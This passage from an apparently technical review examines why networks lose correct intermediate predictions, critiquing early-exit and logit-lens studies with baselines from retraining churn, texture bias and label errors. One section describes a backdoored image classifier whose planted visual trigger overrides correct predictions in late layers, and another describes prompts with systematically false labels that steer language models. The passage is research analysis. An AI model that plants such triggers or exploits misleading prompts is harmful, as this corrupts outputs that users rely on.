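A readout may also favour one class whatever the input, much as Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens favoured certain words. In a two-class task, if the readout at one layer always gives "positive" and the readout at another always gives "negative", every misclassified input has a correct reading at one of those layers, even though neither reading depends on the input.

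### The 90.66% figure for RoBERTa-Large

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAEE*, report a much higher share for RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer language model. When its final prediction was wrong, intermediate layers could have corrected it in 90.66% of cases. The researchers used the logit lens to read the intermediate predictions. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, they added "It was" and a blank to each sentence, and the model filled the blank with "terrible" or "great".

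It is unclear whether the 90.66% figure covers only SST-2, because the text presents the analysis as one on SST-2 but calls the figure an average, so it may include some or all of the paper's eight tasks. This matters little here, because 90.66% is below the level for independent guessing on any of them. Six of the tasks have two classes, and the other two have five and six. Even with six classes, independent guesses for the 23 readings before the last layer would match the true class at least once in more than 98% of cases.

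With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so a misclassified sentence is a never-correct error only if every layer gives the same answer as the final output. On a two-class task, the 90.66% therefore means that the answer changed at least once across the 24 layers in about nine out of ten errors. A little instability is enough to produce that rate, since if the answer had a 10% chance of flipping at each of the 23 steps between layers, 91% of trajectories would contain a flip.

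Some of the flips probably come from layers that give the same answer to almost every sentence. Huang and colleagues also tested AdaInfer, a method that uses a small separate classifier to decide where to exit. On SST-2, it stopped RoBERTa-Large at layer 1, with an accuracy of 50.92%. It also scored exactly 50.92% with Gemma-7B. Two other SST-2 results are 49.08%, which is 100 minus 50.92. This pattern would be expected if each method gave a single answer to every sentence and 50.92% of the sentences belonged to one class. If so, layer 1 would appear to correct every final-layer error on sentences from the class it always predicts.

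RAEE has to choose the exit layer without the true label. It stores which layers gave the right answer for each training example, retrieves the 12 examples most similar to a new input, and exits at the layer with the most support among them. On SST-2 this raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-Large from 83.60% to 84.63%, a gain of about one point. If the 90.66% applies to SST-2, a perfect choice of layer would have raised accuracy to 98.5%, a gain of about 15 points.

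Its gains were far larger on some other tasks. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, accuracy rose from 51.45% to 84.05%. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, it rose from 32.40% to 62.40%. On CR, another sentiment task, accuracy fell from 79.55% to 68.05%.

The large gains are weaker evidence for correct intermediate predictions than they look, because the choice of layer can determine the predicted label. Suppose layer 3 always gives "subjective" and layer 9 always gives "objective". Sending a sentence to the layer that was right for similar training sentences then copies their label. The SUBJ results for Gemma-7B look a lot like this. RAEE reached 90.15%, against 48.05% for the full model, with an average exit layer of 0.51 out of 28. It seems more likely that the answer came from the retrieved examples than from the model's computation in so few layers.

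The gap between possible and actual corrections also exists for trained readouts. In *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2021) attached a classifier to every layer of the language model ALBERT. An "oracle" that used the true label to exit at the first correct classifier was more accurate than the full model. Their own method, in which the classifiers vote, raised accuracy on the SST-2 development set from 92.8% to 93.5%.

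Sun and colleagues treat the classifiers as an ensemble, meaning a group of models whose predictions one combines. An ensemble benefits when its members make different mistakes, so their training loss rewards disagreement:

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{CE}(x_i, y) - \lambda \sum_{i \geq 2} \min_{j<i} \mathrm{CE}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the output distribution of classifier $i$, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when two distributions differ. The first sum pushes each classifier towards the true label $y$, and the second pushes it away from the earlier classifier it most resembles. This is sensible for voting, but cumulative accuracy is a poor measure of the information in the layers, because more disagreement between classifiers can raise it without making any single classifier more accurate.

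### How often a second network is right where the first is wrong

Chance is a weak baseline for good readouts, since many internal classifiers are far more accurate than chance. A stronger baseline is to train the same kind of network again with a different random seed and measure how often the second network is right where the first is wrong. The two networks share no computation, so the second network's correct answers cannot be ones that the first reached in an early layer and later changed.

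The usual measure of such differences is churn, which *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) defines as the expected disagreement between two models' predictions. Churn is at most the sum of the models' error rates, but it can be zero at any accuracy because both models may make the same mistakes. One therefore has to measure it rather than infer it from accuracy alone.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that the disagreement between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 nearly equalled their test error. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of images, and the later paper extends it to networks trained on the same images with different seeds. It also proves that the two quantities are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities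 match how often it is right. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) compares pairs of networks that differ only in their initial weights, only in their training data, or in both, and reports that disagreement estimates test error across various datasets and architectures.

From this one can work out a limit on how many errors a second network gets right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate of both networks and $a$ the share of inputs that only the first gets wrong. Because the error rates are equal, the share that only the second gets wrong is also $a$. Let $d$ be the share that both get wrong with different wrong classes. The disagreement is then $2a + d$. If it equals $\varepsilon$,

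$$\frac{a}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right) \leq \frac{1}{2}.$$

So the second network correctly classifies at most half of the inputs that the first one misclassifies. The share is half if the two networks always choose the same wrong class when both are wrong, 43% if they choose different wrong classes in a quarter of their shared errors, and a third if they do so in half of them.

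In the CIFAR-10 networks of Kaya and colleagues, overthinking errors made up roughly 53% of all errors. A single retrained ResNet-18 could correctly classify close to that share of the original network's errors, even though it makes only one prediction per image and the internal classifiers make six. The 53% is therefore much weaker evidence that later layers turn correct answers into wrong ones. This comparison is rough because the architectures differ and the early internal classifiers are less accurate than a full network, so each would probably correct fewer errors. A fair test would use six separately trained networks whose accuracies match those of the six classifiers. The churn figures above can't replace this test because they come from pairs of full networks.

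The comparison should also use the same test inputs. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measured how often the predicted class flips between retrained models, using three splits into training and test data and ten training seeds for each. On BACE, a dataset of molecules, the flip rate under ordinary training varied by as much as 5.6 percentage points between splits. Differences between training methods within the same split varied less, by at most 3.9 points.

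That study also suggests that both the seed and the training examples matter. Combining networks trained with different seeds did not consistently reduce the flips, but bagging, which combines models trained on random resamples of the data, reduced them on every split. Comparing two networks trained on the same examples may therefore understate how much an input's predicted class depends on chance.

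### Large swings in multi-scale dense networks

Multi-scale dense networks (MSDNets) are image classifiers designed for early exit, with internal classifiers trained jointly with the rest of the network. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023), Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues tracked the probability of the true class from exit to exit on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the test set, both this probability and the accuracy rose at every exit, but individual images behaved very differently. For one image, the probability was about 75% at the second exit, near zero by the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

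For about 25% of the test images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 between some exit and a later one. A fall that large must start from a probability of at least 0.5, so it is more than a small shift between two nearly tied classes. About 30% of images went from a correct prediction to a wrong one at some later exit. This group includes more than overthinking errors, because some of these images have a correct final output.

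Multiplying each exit's prediction by those of all earlier exits removes much of this instability. In the strictest version, each exit either keeps or rules out each class, and a class that has been ruled out can't return. The true class's probability then never falls, provided no exit rules that class out, but accuracy often drops a lot. With a softer version, Jazbec and colleagues made the trajectories much steadier without retraining the networks, and average accuracy stayed the same or improved. Many of the swings therefore seem unnecessary for good final predictions, as one would expect if they were partly noise in the individual exits. However, a systematic fault in particular exits would look similar.

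In the master's thesis *Explaining overthinking in Multi-Scale Dense networks* (Delft University of Technology, 2022), Voorhout looked for the cause of overthinking. Voorhout started from a suggestion by Kaya and colleagues that later classifiers rely on complex features and sometimes detect them in images that don't contain them. Voorhout linked this to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given activation. In an ordinary convolutional network, the receptive field grows with depth, so only later layers can detect features that cover much of the image.

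The first layer of an MSDNet shrinks the image several times to produce grids at several scales, from fine to coarse. Every later layer keeps the coarse grid, and all the classifiers take their input from it. Each number in that grid already depends on the whole image, so the first classifier has as large a receptive field as the last. If the growing receptive field caused overthinking, MSDNets should not show it.

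With five classifiers and 100 passes through the training data, Voorhout found that 18.45% of test images in CIFAR-100 and 15.50% in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had a correct prediction followed by a wrong one. Heatmaps of the image regions that each classifier relied on showed no clear pattern with depth. These results rule out the receptive field as a general explanation, but it could still contribute in ordinary networks such as VGG-16. They also don't exclude other ways in which features might become more complex with depth.

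Voorhout then tested whether the classifiers specialise in different kinds of image. If they do, a separate network should be able to tell from an image which classifier suits it best. The test had these steps:

1. Train an MSDNet with five classifiers on 80% of the training images.
2. Run the other 20% through it and give each image the number of its most suitable classifier. Only classifiers that were right can qualify, and among them a score favours high confidence and low computation.
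3. Leave out images that no classifier got right.
4. Train a separate network, a ResNet with 34 layers, to predict the number from the image alone.

The images in step 2 have to be ones the MSDNet wasn't trained on. The first classifier correctly classified 75% of its training images and 61% of the held-out ones. Voorhout's original rule labelled each image with the number of the first classifier to get it right, so at least three quarters of the labels on the training images would have been "1".

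Voorhout tested whether the procedure could detect specialisation by using artificial images with one, two or four handwritten digits. When an image had more than one digit, the correct answer was the largest digit minus the smallest. All five classifiers could handle single digits, but the later ones were much better at the harder images. The separate network chose the right classifier 51.83% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 27% for always giving the most common answer.

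The task was easier for real photographs because the separate network only had to choose between the first and last classifiers. It scored 43.25% on CIFAR-100 and 49.92% on SVHN, while guessing would give about 50% on either. Changing the learning rate made little difference. A measure of visual clutter, based on how much fine detail an image contains, also did not distinguish between the images each classifier got right.

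Voorhout concluded that specialisation is unlikely and that randomness in training is the more probable cause. Joint training minimises the average loss over all classifiers, so an update that improves four of them and worsens the fifth can still lower the average. Which classifier gets worse may depend on the initial weights and the order of the images. If it is a late classifier, a correct early prediction is followed by a wrong later one.

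The case for this explanation rests mostly on ruling out alternatives, which has not been done completely. Many of the labels in the test must have come from images that both the first and the last classifier got right, where the label reflects only confidence and the amount of computation. The test therefore provides little evidence about the images on which the true class was lost. The separate network was also trained on fewer than 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. Its score of 43.25% is oddly far below chance, perhaps because the balance of labels differed between its training and test images. Voorhout acknowledges that specialisation could exist but be too weak to detect, and leaves proof of the proposed explanation to future work.

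The proposed mechanism also can't explain every case, because it requires the classifiers to compete for the same weights during training. In the frozen VGG-16 of Kaya and colleagues, the internal classifiers didn't affect the network's weights, and overthinking errors still occurred.

Some support for the randomness theory comes from a training method that feeds each classifier's result into the next and trains the earlier classifiers to imitate the last. In Voorhout's experiments, this method lowered the rate from 18.45% to 14.33% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.50% to 11.29% on SVHN. But training classifiers to agree would lower these rates whatever caused the disagreement.

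Retraining would be a direct test, but Voorhout did not try it. If 18% of images lose the true class in each of two runs, and which images lose it is purely random, about 3% should lose it in both ($0.18^2 \approx 0.03$). A larger overlap would suggest that something about the images contributes. Some overlap above 3% is certain because easy images rarely lose the true class in any run, so the calculation should compare images of similar difficulty.

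Results from other networks suggest that the overlap would be substantial for some images. Across many separately trained ResNet-18 networks, the predictions for the 100 extreme CIFAR-10 images in Baldock and colleagues' study were usually correct at a middle layer and wrong afterward. Randomness in a single training run can't produce such a consistent pattern. It may still explain many ordinary cases, but nobody can tell how many from a single trained network.

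### What a count of overthinking errors has to exceed

A researcher can get the comparison level for a real network from its trajectories. The guessing formula can't provide it, because nobody knows the number of plausible classes or how strongly the layers depend on each other. For example, the researcher can count how often "cat" appears among the intermediate predictions for cat photographs that the network finally labels "dog", and compare that with how often it appears for dog photographs that the network correctly labels "dog". If "cat" appears just as often for the dog photographs, its appearance for the misclassified ones is not evidence that a layer recognised the cat.

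The 90.66% for RoBERTa-Large needs this check. If "great" also appears at some layer for nine out of ten negative reviews that the model classifies correctly, the figure measures only how unstable the readings are. A higher rate among misclassified reviews than among correctly classified ones would be evidence that the layers carried information about the true class that the final output did not use.

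To blame the later layers for the errors, the share of errors with a correct early reading should exceed the share that separately trained networks classify correctly, with as many networks as readouts and matching accuracies. Based on the ResNet-18 results, a single retrained network of equal accuracy would correctly classify up to half of the CIFAR-10 images that the original network gets wrong. None of the counts for image networks has passed such a test.

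Even if there were more correct early readings than chance and training randomness would produce, the excess would fit several causes equally well. Overly complex features, conflicts between jointly trained classifiers and misleading labels can all turn a correct early reading into a wrong output. To support one of these causes, researchers have to either predict which inputs will lose the true class and confirm the prediction in retrained networks, or remove the suspected cause and show that fewer inputs lose the true class.

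## Experiments on why a correct intermediate prediction is lost

When a network drops a correct intermediate prediction, it is tempting to suppose that the later layers discovered something new in the image. In a plain feedforward network this is impossible. Each layer computes only from the activations before it, so for the true class $y$ and the activations $h_k$ after layer $k$,

$$I(y; h_{k+1}) \leq I(y; h_k).$$

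Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This rule is the data processing inequality. A later layer can't add information about this particular image, although its weights contain knowledge from training about what bananas or cats look like. The layer can only make existing information easier to extract, change how much it influences the prediction, or discard it.

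The inequality holds for all of a layer's activations together, but in a transformer, a single token's vector can still gain information from other tokens through attention. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) traces lost correct answers in language models mainly to attention heads in late layers.

### A two-class example

Suppose a network must choose between "banana" and "ice cream" for a photograph of a half-peeled banana. In this invented example, the long, curved shape is worth 2 points for "banana", and the creamy texture is worth 3 points for "ice cream". If a layer weights shape by $a$ and texture by $b$, the score is $z = 2a - 3b$, and the probability of "banana" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

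| Layer | Shape weight $a$ | Texture weight $b$ | Score $z$ | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Late, texture outweighs shape | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Late, shape discarded | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 43% |

The texture was in the pixels but barely affected the early prediction. In the second row, later layers give the texture more weight, and it outweighs the shape. In the third row, the texture has no more weight than before, and the prediction changes because the shape information is gone. Both are overthinking errors with the same trajectory, but a new probe on the last layer could still recover the shape in the second row and not in the third.

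In practice, the early prediction is often made with less than 85% confidence, so less contrary evidence is needed to overturn it. Kaya and colleagues report that correct intermediate predictions had an average confidence of about 0.3 when the final output was wrong, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions.

Real networks seem to discard some shape information and give the rest less weight than texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used artificial images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Linear classifiers fitted to the last convolutional block of a frozen ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66.2% of these images and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With a final classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network named the shape in only 13.5% of the images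 and the texture in 48.2%. Most of the shape information was therefore available in the last convolutional block, but texture outweighed it in the final classification.

ResNet-50 lost some information about shape when it averaged each channel of its last grid into one number, which made shape harder to identify. The same happened in the final layers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network.

### Misleading fine detail

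Kaya and colleagues suggest that early layers recognise the prominent object, while later ones pick up finer details that are irrelevant and sometimes belong to another class. Their evidence comes from some of the 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only the first internal classifier of VGG-16 got right. They compared this classifier with the final output using Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influence a prediction.

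One image shows a banana that the network's final classifier labels "ice cream". According to Kaya and colleagues, the first classifier focuses on the banana's simple overall structure, while details such as the exposed top mislead the final classifier. The other heat maps show a similar contrast between general structure and fine detail.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the pictures don't test it. The 46 images are about 1% of VGG-16's errors, and they are unusual in that every later classifier got them wrong.

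Chance could also produce 46 such images. The other five classifiers and the final output were all wrong on roughly 2,550 images. A first classifier that guessed among all 200 classes would be right on about 13 of those images, and one that guessed among 55 candidates that included the true class would be right on about 46.

The heat maps also lack a comparison group. An early classifier may respond to general structure and a late one to detail on every image, including those that both classify correctly. Linking the detail to the error would require a stronger contrast on images where the correct prediction is lost than on images where it is kept. Even then, someone would have to alter the exposed top of the banana and check whether the output changed to show that this detail caused the error.

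The broader idea that networks move from coarse shape to texture has mixed support. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) gave each photograph several artificial textures to make pairs of images with the same shape or the same texture. They estimated what share of neurons in each stage of ResNet-50 respond to what a pair has in common. The share encoding shape, meaning the object's silhouette, rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the fifth, while the share encoding texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%.

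These trends conflict with a simple progression from shape to texture. They don't rule out the banana example, because texture neurons still outnumber shape neurons two to one in the last stage. The number of neurons is also a weak indicator of how much each kind affects the prediction.

Researchers also disagree about how much the final output depends on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) argued that the dependence is strong, using images with conflicting shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture signal in those images was unusually strong because the textures contained pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object.

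Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with 36 squares, which also breaks up small parts. In that last condition, people kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern method kept 62%.

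So the detail that misleads a late layer may be a small piece of shape, such as the tip of a peeled banana, rather than a texture. But Burgert and colleagues mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so their results describe what the network normally relies on, not why it makes errors.

A single pattern can mislead a network. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) shows a person in zebra-patterned clothes whom a network confidently labels "zebra". The study attributes such errors to frequency shortcuts, small sets of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine repeating patterns) that are enough for the network to predict a class. Blending the zebra-patterned cloth into a picture of a horse made the network more confident in "zebra". The study looks only at final outputs, so it doesn't show whether an earlier layer would have classified the person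 or the horse correctly.

### Later layers fitted too closely to the training images

Late layers may also work well on images like those in the training set but badly on others. Earlier layers, which are less specialised, might then classify an unusual image correctly before the later ones get it wrong. If so, corrupting the images should increase the proportion of errors in which an earlier layer was right.

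Mehra and colleagues tested networks with six internal classifiers on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. The table compares the share of images that at least one exit classified correctly with the accuracy of a separately trained standard network. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Network and images | Standard network correct | At least one exit correct | Difference, % of images | Difference, % of standard network's errors |
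|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, clean | 93.2% | 96.4% | 3.3 | 48% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, corrupted | 70.4% | 80.3% | 9.9 | 34% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10, clean | 91.2% | 96.3% | 5.1 | 58% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 80.1% | 13.4 | 40% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100, clean | 68.9% | 83.6% | 14.7 | 47% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100, corrupted | 42.2% | 60.3% | 18.1 | 31% |

Under corruption, the difference grows as a share of all images but shrinks as a share of errors in every case. Corruption seems to increase overthinking errors more slowly than errors on images that no exit classifies correctly. It therefore harms early predictions too, which would be unexpected if the late layers were the main weakness. The comparison is approximate because the standard network is separate from the one with exits, and Mehra and colleagues trained the exits jointly with the rest of the network.

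They also tried two remedies. One adjusts the network to the average and spread of the activations that corrupted images produce. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 10% but made no difference to overthinking, so a simple shift in the scale of the activations probably isn't why correct predictions are lost. The other, AugMix, trains the network on mixtures of altered images. It reduced the number of images that were correct at one exit and wrong at a later one. This fits the idea that a narrow training set contributes to the problem, although AugMix changes the early layers as well as the late ones.

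The evidence is stronger for images from rare subgroups. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear probes to the layers of frozen networks. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) One dataset they used, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds, usually against matching backgrounds, so water birds on land are rare. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men are one of the rare groups.

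For each dataset, Uselis and Oh report the accuracy on the subgroup where it is lowest. With probes fitted only to the original training data, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Probe on the last layer before the output | Probe on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The advantage of earlier layers was much smaller for other changes. It was 2 to 5 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, about 2 points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture, and less than 1 point on two other sets of unusual ImageNet-style pictures. Uselis and Oh also used some of the unusual images to choose the best earlier layer, so the comparison slightly favors that layer.

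They then fitted new probes to images from the changed distribution, to help distinguish information that later layers discard from information that they only weight badly. On Waterbirds, the new probes reached 94.0% at the seventh of eight layers and 93.9% at the eighth, compared with 86.7% and 79.4% for the original probes. The eighth layer therefore still contained the information needed to classify the rare birds, but a probe fitted to the training data didn't use it properly.

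Coloured handwritten digits gave a different result. Colour is a clue to the digit in the training images, but that link changes in the test images. Even when trained on plenty of images from the changed distribution, the probe on a ResNet's last layer was 16.8 points less accurate than the one on the best earlier layer. The last layer seems to have lost information, at least in a form a linear probe can use. In a vision transformer, the gap was only 1.1 points.

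To see where in the network rare images start to look unfamiliar, Uselis and Oh compared distances between activations. For images of one group, such as blond men, they calculated

$$\mathrm{sens}_\ell = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared distance from training to test images at layer } \ell}{\text{mean squared distance among training images at layer } \ell} \right|.$$

A score of 0 means that new images of a group are as close to the group's training images as the training images are to one another. For rare groups, the score was clearly higher at the last layer before the output than at the intermediate layers. The late layers had pulled the group's training images together without doing the same for new ones. Uselis and Oh relate this to neural collapse, in which the last layer maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point.

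This may explain why the networks of Baldock and colleagues classified ostriches correctly in the middle layers but misclassified them later. Ostriches are rare among the birds in CIFAR-10, much as blond men are rare in CelebA. But Uselis and Oh compared accuracies for whole groups and did not follow individual images from layer to layer, so this connection is a guess.

### A planted trigger

In one experiment, the cause of the lost prediction is known. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 with a backdoor, which is training that makes the network give a chosen class whenever a small visual mark appears in the image. The network was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When the mark was present, it gave the chosen class for 98% of images and was correct for 12%.

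They froze the network and attached internal classifiers. The share of marked images with a correct prediction was

- 87% at the fourth internal classifier,
- 76% at the fifth,
- 38% at the sixth, and
- 12% at the final output.

At least 75% of all marked images were thus correct at the fourth classifier and wrong at the end. The network probably lost almost all its correct predictions for images outside the chosen class. That class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, and its images count as correct when the backdoor works. If they were among the marked images, they would account for about 10 of the remaining 12 points.

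The experiment shows that a small feature can override strong evidence for the true class, mostly in the last few layers, and that intermediate predictions can reveal when this happens. It can't show how often natural errors arise this way, because training the network to respond to the mark created the backdoor.

The 87% is also consistent with the fourth layer already containing a clear signal of the mark. If the internal classifiers were fitted only to unmarked images, they would not have learned what the mark signifies, so the fourth layer's classifier might not use that signal.

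The zebra-patterned cloth may be a natural counterpart, since it also pushes different images towards one class. But real zebras have the pattern, so here the network learned a useful clue and applied it too widely.

### Wrong labels and images with several objects

ImageNet's true labels are often wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed they are right. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images and draw a box around every object that a viewer notices straight away. The paper reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained no object from any ImageNet class.

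Even a correct label may not name the most obvious object in a picture. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually comes from the search query that found the picture. If an early layer predicts "desk" for a photograph labelled "desk" and the final output is "computer keyboard", both predictions may correctly name objects in the photograph.

Wrong labels are much more common among misclassified images than among all images. Using the new annotations, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 28% of the images a ResNet-50 misclassified had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.

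For more than a quarter of that ResNet-50's errors, then, an intermediate prediction that matches the label is wrong. The later layers may have corrected a mistake by changing that prediction, but the usual definition would count this as an overthinking error.

Outputs that match a wrong label are not rare either. The ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of all images, and its errors on mislabelled images made up about 7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all images had a wrong label, its output matched the wrong label for the other 4%. The network probably learned similar mistakes from its training labels, and probes fitted to those labels could learn them too.

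Label errors explain few of the overthinking errors on CIFAR-10. Guo reports that only 0.8% of its test images received most of their human votes for a class other than the label. Kaya and colleagues' networks made overthinking errors on 4% of CIFAR-10 images, so even if every mislabelled image were among them, four fifths of these errors would remain. Tiny ImageNet consists of reduced ImageNet pictures, so wrong and incomplete labels probably matter more there.

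Stronger networks may have a larger share of defensible errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every error that a few of the best ImageNet models of the time still made on a version of the test that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half were not actually errors, but human reviewers found 40% obviously wrong.

However, people don't always agree on what counts as a wrong label. Guo compared the new annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images, and the two agreed for only 86% of the images on whether the original label was right.

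In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) describe an error that shows how two classes can compete inside a network. They grouped the activations at each layer into recurring visual concepts and estimated how strongly each concept contributes to those in later layers. The network classified an image labelled "tiger cat" as "boxer", a breed of dog. The lower half of the image activated a chain of concepts for striped cats, but the upper half activated a chain for boxers that outweighed it.

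Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure to resolve conflicting features. Their description would also fit a photograph of both a cat and a dog, for which "boxer" would be a defensible answer. This is a single example, and they did not remove the boxer concepts from the image to see whether the output returned to "tiger cat".

### Tests on a single misclassified image

Each of these causes predicts something different about what happens when a researcher changes the image or checks its label.

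| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Ask several people to label the image without seeing the original label | They reject the original label |
| Several objects | Crop the image to each object in turn | The network names each object correctly |
| Trigger or similar pattern | Cover the pattern, then add it to unrelated images | Covering it restores the true class, and adding it moves the other images to the same wrong class |
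| Misleading fine detail | Smooth or replace the detail but keep the outline | The final output returns to the true class, and the early prediction stays the same |
| Unfamiliar kind of image | Keep the object and its details, but replace the unusual background or remove the corruption | The true class returns, and in the original image the activations move away from the training images at the layers where it was lost |

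It makes sense to check the label and look for other objects first, because the remaining tests depend on knowing the true class and on the final output being wrong.

The last two causes are the hardest to separate. Blurring the banana removes the misleading detail, but it also makes the photograph less like the training images. Noise is both a fine detail and a departure from the training data. A researcher can reduce this problem by applying the same blur to bananas that the network classifies correctly. If the blur often changes those predictions too, its effect on the misclassified banana is weak evidence about the cause. Replacing only the exposed top with peel would separate the two causes better.

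Trying many changes until one restores the true class is not a test either. Guo took the images that a ResNet-50 misclassified in the standard view and ran 324 crops of each through the network. At least one crop produced the assigned label for 90% of the correctly labeled images, but also for 78% of the incorrectly labeled ones. The researcher therefore has to choose the change in advance and compare it with others of similar size.

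If one of the changes restores the true class, a new probe on the last layer can show whether evidence for that class was still present but outweighed, or had been lost. If none of them does, the correct early prediction may have been an accident of training, which retraining the network could reveal. Alternatively, the readout may have relied on information that the network itself does not use.

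## Studies of language models choosing among fixed answers

In language models, researchers can test more directly why a correct intermediate prediction disappears. They can change the worked examples in a prompt, switch off single components, or copy activations from one forward pass into another. In the main experiments below, the model answers with the first token it generates, so all the readings for an answer come from one forward pass.

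### Reading the answer at each layer

A multiple-choice prompt ends just before the answer letter. The vector at that last position can draw on the whole prompt, so researchers read the answer there, usually with the logit lens. If $s_\ell(c)$ is the score of an allowed answer $c$ at layer $\ell$, and $y$ is the correct answer, the margin is

$$m_\ell = s_\ell(y) - \max_{c \neq y} s_\ell(c).$$

The intermediate prediction is correct when the margin is positive. Suppose the correct answer is B and its closest competitor is A. If B scores 5.0 and A scores 4.1 at layer 12, the margin is 0.9. If B scores 6.8 and A scores 7.5 at layer 20, the margin is −0.7, so the prediction is now wrong even though B's score rose.

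A tokenizer can have several tokens for the same answer letter, for example with and without a space in front. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, therefore groups all the tokens for a letter into one score.

A bigger problem is that a layer may favour one answer whatever the question, as some layers of RoBERTa-Large probably do. Gupta and colleagues found that early layers mostly rank common tokens highest, and that later layers replace them as they use more of the context. Some answer tokens are more common than others. For example, "great" is more common than "terrible", and "A" is also an English article. If the correct answers were spread evenly across four options, an early layer that always scored A highest could match the true answer in about a quarter of all errors.

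One of two ways to correct for such preferences is calibration, which *Overthinking the Truth* uses. In a two-class task, a reading counts as correct if the true label's probability is above its median over the dataset. Suppose a layer gives "positive" a median probability of 90%. A review at 95% counts as positive and one at 85% as negative, although the layer ranks "positive" first for both. Calibration removes the constant preference but makes each reading depend on the other inputs in the dataset.

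The second correction uses pairs of prompts. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, wrote pairs that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer, such as a negation, and share the same two candidate answers. At each layer, Deng subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's:

$$\mathrm{DiD}(\ell) = m^a_\ell - m^b_\ell, \qquad m^x_\ell = s^x_\ell(t_{pos}) - s^x_\ell(t_{neg}).$$

Here $t_{pos}$ is the right answer to prompt $a$ and $t_{neg}$ the right answer to prompt $b$. If a layer has a constant bias of 3 points towards $t_{pos}$, and the prompts shift the margin by +1 and −1, the margins are 4 and 2. The layer ranks $t_{pos}$ first for both prompts, but the difference of 2 shows that its scores shift towards the right answer when the prompt changes. This difference describes the pair, though, and doesn't show which answer the layer ranks first for either prompt.

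### Wrong labels in the prompt's examples

The clearest causal evidence on lost answers comes from *Overthinking the Truth*, in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models examples with wrong labels. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. In the main condition, the researchers shifted all the labels in a fixed way. For example, they labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets.

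With 40 wrongly labelled examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correctly labelled ones. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and prompts with half the labels right lowered it by 12. The model was mostly copying the pattern in the wrong labels rather than making unsystematic errors. On tasks with more than two classes, the rate at which it chose the shifted label roughly doubled as the number of examples grew to 40.

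Accuracy measured at the early layers was about the same with correct and wrong examples. The two curves then separated sharply at the critical layer, which the study defines as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size. After that layer, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. The separation came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B, and at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B.

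The researchers then removed parts of the network above a chosen layer (16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX). Each transformer layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The table gives the average calibrated accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

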